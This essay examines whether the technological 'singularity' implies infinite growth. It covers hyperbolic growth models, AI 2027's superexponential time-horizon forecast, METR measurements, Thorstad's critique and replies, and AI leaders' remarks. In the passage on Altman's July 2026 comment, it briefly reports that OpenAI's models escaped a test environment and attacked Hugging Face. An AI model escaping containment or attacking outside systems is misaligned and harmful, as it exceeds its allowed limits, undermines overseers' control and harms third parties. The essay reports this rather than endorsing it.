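In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a related model to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years. His version included random shocks, so it gave a range of dates at which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model was incomplete, not as a forecast, and that the world economy might be less stable than its recent steady growth suggests.

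*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that automation might make growth rates rise forever while output stays finite at every date. This happens, for example, if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate. The stock of machines then grows double exponentially, as computing does in Kurzweil's account. Output can reach infinity at a finite date if machines also do all the research and each discovery makes the next one easier. But the paper also stresses that growth may depend on tasks that are essential and hard to improve. One slow task of this kind can hold back the whole economy, however fast everything else improves.

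These authors treat an infinity as a failure of the model because every growth equation leaves things out. Von Foerster's formula has no term for living space or for the time a pregnancy takes. These omissions had little effect on the fit when the world had 300 million people, but they would matter long before it had 62 trillion. The blow-up date is still useful because the trend has to break by then. It does not show what comes next, which could be a collapse, a steady level or ordinary exponential growth.

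### Infinite time horizons in AI 2027

A more recent model contains an infinity that is easier to defend. AI 2027, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Its timelines model used the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. One version of the forecast assumed "superexponential" growth, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite within a finite time.

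Together, these doublings take ten times as long as the first one. If the first takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. In June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the forecasters for choosing a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date and for giving little reason for that choice.

The forecasters replied that an infinite horizon makes sense. If an AI can do every task that humans can do, however long, then there is no task length at which it starts to fail more than half the time. Similarly, a student's number of correct answers per mistake becomes infinite once the student stops making mistakes, but the student's ability is still finite. This reply answers the objection to infinity itself but does not justify the particular curve, because the date depends heavily on the assumption that each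 doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each took 5% less time, the horizon would become infinite after ten years instead of five.

Early results seemed to count against the superexponential curve. In August 2025, a commenter on the discussion page *tdo's Shortform* (2025) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at a stricter standard of 80% success, while the curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Progress has since sped up. By November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that AI research was accelerating several months ahead of the scenario. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario's horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and found them more than a hundred times too long. Both assessments could be right, because benchmark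 tasks are tidier than most real work.

### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

METR's measurements show a shrinking doubling time. METR (2026) put it at about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

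The trend holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take and found that the doubling times moved by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. But the statistician William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This difference could have made earlier progress look too fast, but it does not explain the recent speedup, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes. The trend also mainly covers tasks with checkable answers. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models did worse when METR tested their judgement, and METR's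 staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Even a perfectly measured acceleration would not establish that growth reaches infinity in finite time. Suppose one doubling of the horizon takes eight months and the next takes four. If the doubling time keeps halving, the horizon becomes infinite after 16 months. If the doubling times are instead 8 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on (8, 4, 2.7 and 2 months), their total grows without limit, as with Kurzweil's steps, so the horizon is finite at every date. If every later doubling also takes four months, growth has moved from one exponential to a faster one. A longer record would distinguish these cases better, but any finite record fits both curves that reach infinity in finite time and curves that do not.

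Studying the mechanism is a better way to choose between them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company. According to Mowshowitz's summary, its central estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

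*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguished the claim that AI will soon automate this research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power, better AI must provide more research labour, that labour must raise total research effort, and that effort must improve AI enough to repeat the cycle faster. Davidson thought the doubled speed ruled out the strongest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the cycle later. He concluded that it "could go either way". He expected full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if the acceleration did not continue.

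## How the infinite reading spread, and which objections depend on it

The infinite reading also spread through explanations of the word "singularity" that didn't involve a growth model. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Vinge for *Wired* magazine from about 1995, Kevin Kelly described a singularity as "the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite" and asked what that meant for culture. Kelly later called the singularity an illusion.

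Vinge replied that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, it would be only a small leap to machines smarter than any human. He said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He gave this answer about three years before he explicitly denied the infinite reading in 1998, which makes it less likely that he invented the explanation then to satisfy critics. But he did not correct or comment on the infinity in Kelly's definition, so readers could easily have thought he accepted it.

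### Definitions that start from infinity

In 2004 Brad Templeton, who had published a hypertext edition of one of Vinge's novels, asked for a replacement term in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. He thought the word was wrong for people who knew its mathematical meaning and meaningless to everyone else. He argued that Vinge's transition would be continuous, like the development of language, in which nobody could name the second when humans became capable of Shakespeare. He wanted a metaphor like a blind corner, which people can't see around until they reach it. The writer Damien Broderick suggested "the Spike", though that suggests a vertical curve even more strongly. When another reader objected that mathematical singularities do connote infinity, Templeton answered that Vinge's does not go to infinity.

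Other writers made infinity part of the definition. Baird (2013), in *When will the technological singularity occur?*, defined the singularity as an event in which advances in technology become "essentially infinite", and said that it would never happen. Baird, a physicist at West Texas A&M University, thought believers arrived at this idea by extending a doubling every two years, though such a doubling never reaches infinity. "Essentially infinite" could just mean enormous, but some of his objections address the literal claim, such as his point that nobody can build an infinitely tall elevator shaft.

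The computer scientist Ed Felten was more careful. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that Vinge had borrowed a mathematical term for a growth rate that goes to infinity, though the term actually has a broader meaning. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to improve at an infinite rate. He put off until his next post the question of what the singularity could be if it was not a literal one. A reader, Marcelo Lima, understood the singularity much as Vinge defined it, as the point where machines surpass human intelligence and can build still better machines, however fast they improve.

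Some writers still explain the name "singularity" as a reference to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, "usually because it's shot off toward infinity", and takes the function to be the rate of progress. The programmer Tim Tyler complained in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that the word strongly suggests growth toward infinity, although practically no futurists believe in it. He preferred Good's term "intelligence explosion".

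### Dates given in 2025 and 2026

The most exact recent date for the singularity comes from a half-joking blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolic curves to five measures of AI progress and arrived at a Tuesday in 2034, with a countdown precise to the millisecond. A straight line fitted four of the measures better. The date came entirely from the fifth, a count of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, so correcting three wrong test scores did not change it. Pedersen explained that the date marks the point where the model breaks, not a day when people will publish infinitely many papers.

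Pedersen also concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement accelerated, but his data do not support the claim about machines. One of his measures was a test on which no model can score above 100%, so scores could never have followed a curve to infinity. Another was the logarithm of how much AI output a dollar buys, so a straight line means that the output per dollar grew exponentially.

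Other dates come from opinion surveys. Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* collected 8,590 predictions and reported in May 2025 that surveys of AI researchers pointed to about 2040. The predictions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across all cognitive tasks. ZME Science's article on the analysis had "singularity timeline" in its web address but referred to AGI in its text. By November 2026 the collection had grown to 10,000 predictions, and Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* put AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s but described its chart as showing the expected year of the singularity. None of these predictions measures a growth curve, and a forecast of human-level AI is also a forecast of Vinge's singularity only if the leap from there to superhuman AI is as small as he told *Wired* it would be.

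In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". They called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported the figures behind the announcement. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the number of companies incorporating through one of its products more than doubled. The typical new customer of 2026 was also earning 50% more than the typical new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. These increases are large but finite, and they measure business activity, not machine intelligence.

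### What AI company leaders meant

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used "singularity" for a gradual change. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", that digital superintelligence was close, and that so far the experience was much less weird than it seemed it should be. Kahn (2025), in the *Fortune* article *Past the event horizon?*, took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* described the forecast as feedback loops in which AI speeds up research, research produces better AI and robots, and robots build the infrastructure for more AI. Such loops can produce hyperbolic growth, but Altman emphasized how ordinary the change would feel. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, attacked the essay for implying that everything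 would be fine.

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Two news reports of 27 July explained his remark differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described it as AI surpassing humans. In the interview, Altman talked about superintelligence, which he and his colleagues had once discussed without expecting to see it. He seems to have meant that the transition to superintelligence had begun.

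Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attack did not show a singularity. The models had not set their own goals or learned to sustain themselves, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's standard is autonomy, which Vinge's definition does not mention.

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", and repeated the claim in July in reply to a post about recent AI advances, without defining the word either time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Kahn, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year, and credited Vinge with defining it as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that humans struggle to keep up. But Vinge called this speed a side effect, not the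 definition. None of these remarks described progress as infinite.

### "Nothing grows forever"

The most common reply to the infinite reading is that every growth process meets a limit. Baird gave the example of a bridge resonating in the wind. Its oscillations grow exponentially. If they continued, the bridge would eventually swing to the moon and back, but it breaks long before then. This is a good argument against infinite growth but a poor one against dangerous or transformative growth, because a finite oscillation is enough to destroy the bridge.

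Felten added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this seemed mistaken. World output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, he said, but over longer periods almost every measure of human output had grown faster than that. Population growth, for example, had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and finally 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year before limits took over. He said that most people would count a very large increase as a singularity. At 10% the economy doubles about every seven years, and at 100% every year. Physical limits don't rule out either rate for a short period.

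Baird's other objections do not depend on infinity. He noted that the airspeed record had stood for 37 years and that Americans received fewer patents per person in 1995 than in 1915. Both facts count against a general acceleration of technology, even a finite one. He also argued that computers cannot do anything new, so human intelligence limits progress. That claim would rule out Vinge's singularity, but it is now false. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an AI model on more than 370 open mathematical problems, including some of the field's most famous conjectures.

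Critics had some excuse for attacking an infinity, since Vinge admitted that the word "singularity" implies one and Kurzweil introduced it with a graph of a function that goes to infinity. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out that the best-fitting formula for Kurzweil's own "Countdown to Singularity" chart is basically the same hyperbolic function, though Kurzweil did not notice. Some advocates used hyperbolic models on purpose. In one that Nick Bostrom published in 2014, machine intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

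### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

That summary of Bostrom's model comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, whose criticism does not depend on the infinite reading. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he defined the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He counted sustained exponential growth as enough to meet this definition.

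Thorstad began from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, then gave four reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteen-fold. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. AI researchers might work faster than humans, but they too would be left with the harder ideas.

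Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Physical limits, too, can slow growth long before it becomes infinite. The transistors in the best chips were already about ten atoms wide.

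Finally, Thorstad argued that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing had produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he found implausible.

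This argument depends on the choice of scale. In chess, each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizons are now a good candidate, though they mostly cover tasks with checkable answers. They also rose while companies were greatly increasing their spending on AI, so they do not show that growth would continue if spending stopped rising.

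Thorstad also found the positive arguments too weak to overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer makes a proportionately more intelligent machine, citing the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could. Thorstad replied that one example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, cannot show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement. Bostrom claimed that roughly constant effort doubled computing capacity every 18 months. But the effort had been increasing, as Harris (2024) explained in *Summary*, an online forum post presenting Thorstad's paper.

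### Replies to Thorstad

In the forum discussion, Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, argued that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas become much harder to find. This prediction assumes that AI can do most useful work and that people can spend the resulting income on more AI workers. Each new idea then takes more work to find, but more workers are looking for ideas. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, and that his subject was the technological singularity, not the economic one. Matthew Barnett saw no real distinction, since technology is the main cause of long-term economic growth.

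Thorstad was less convincing about history. He called it "deeply misleading" to say that accelerating growth had been the norm, because the fastest sustained growth on record is exponential and the world had merely moved from slower to faster modes of growth. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this sounded very much like acceleration. Thorstad himself acknowledges in his paper that population may have grown hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century. But he is right that past acceleration does not guarantee more, as the later history of population shows.

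Two other participants challenged the bottleneck argument. RobertM asked why bottlenecks had not stopped AI from becoming superhuman at chess and Go. But a program can practise a board game without waiting for a factory or a laboratory, so these successes are weak evidence about research that depends on either. calebp observed that developers can often substitute one input for another. If data is scarce, for example, they can write algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Substitution makes a single shortage less likely to stop progress, but the shortage may still slow it.

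Harris thought some of the disagreement was about what the hypothesis claims. An AI that can do most paid work might greatly speed up the economy without being able to overpower humanity, so Sevilla's models do not establish the superintelligence Thorstad doubted. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the middle position that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. This seems about right, because Thorstad's objections are strong against a thousandfold rise in intelligence within months but much weaker against research that runs several times faster for a few years. They also do not rule out superhuman AI that arrives slowly, which Vinge would still have called a singularity.

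### What evidence would bear on each claim

No measurement could confirm that a quantity grows infinitely, because every measured value is finite and a curve that fits past data may not fit future data. A physical limit on the quantity is enough to refute the claim. METR's time horizon is an exception to this, because it can become infinite without any physical quantity becoming infinite.

Fast finite growth is easier to test. In the forum discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that a singularity would mean the economy growing more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26% a year. National accounts would show whether that happened. Stripe's figures are much weaker evidence because they cover one company's customers. A separate analysis of US census data, which Kahn also reported, found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the formation of larger ones. The most useful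 evidence for Thorstad's question would be how fast AI improves when AI does the research and computing power stays fixed.

Superhuman intelligence can be identified without a growth curve, by comparing machines with people, preferably the best experts on new problems across many fields. Tyler pointed out that humans vary widely and that machines already exceed them at some tasks while lagging at others, so machines would overtake people gradually. This makes it hard to set an exact date, but machines could still eventually surpass people in every field.

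The claim that prediction will fail is the hardest to test, because people were bad at forecasting long before AI. Researchers would have to record forecasts in advance and check whether accuracy fell as AI improved, compared with forecasts over similar periods in the past. They would also have to test understanding separately, since people may fail to foresee a result and still understand it afterwards. Some mathematicians expect to need months or even years to work through OpenAI's proofs. If they succeed, the proofs were difficult but not beyond human understanding. If experts repeatedly failed to understand results they could confirm were correct, that would support Vinge's claim.
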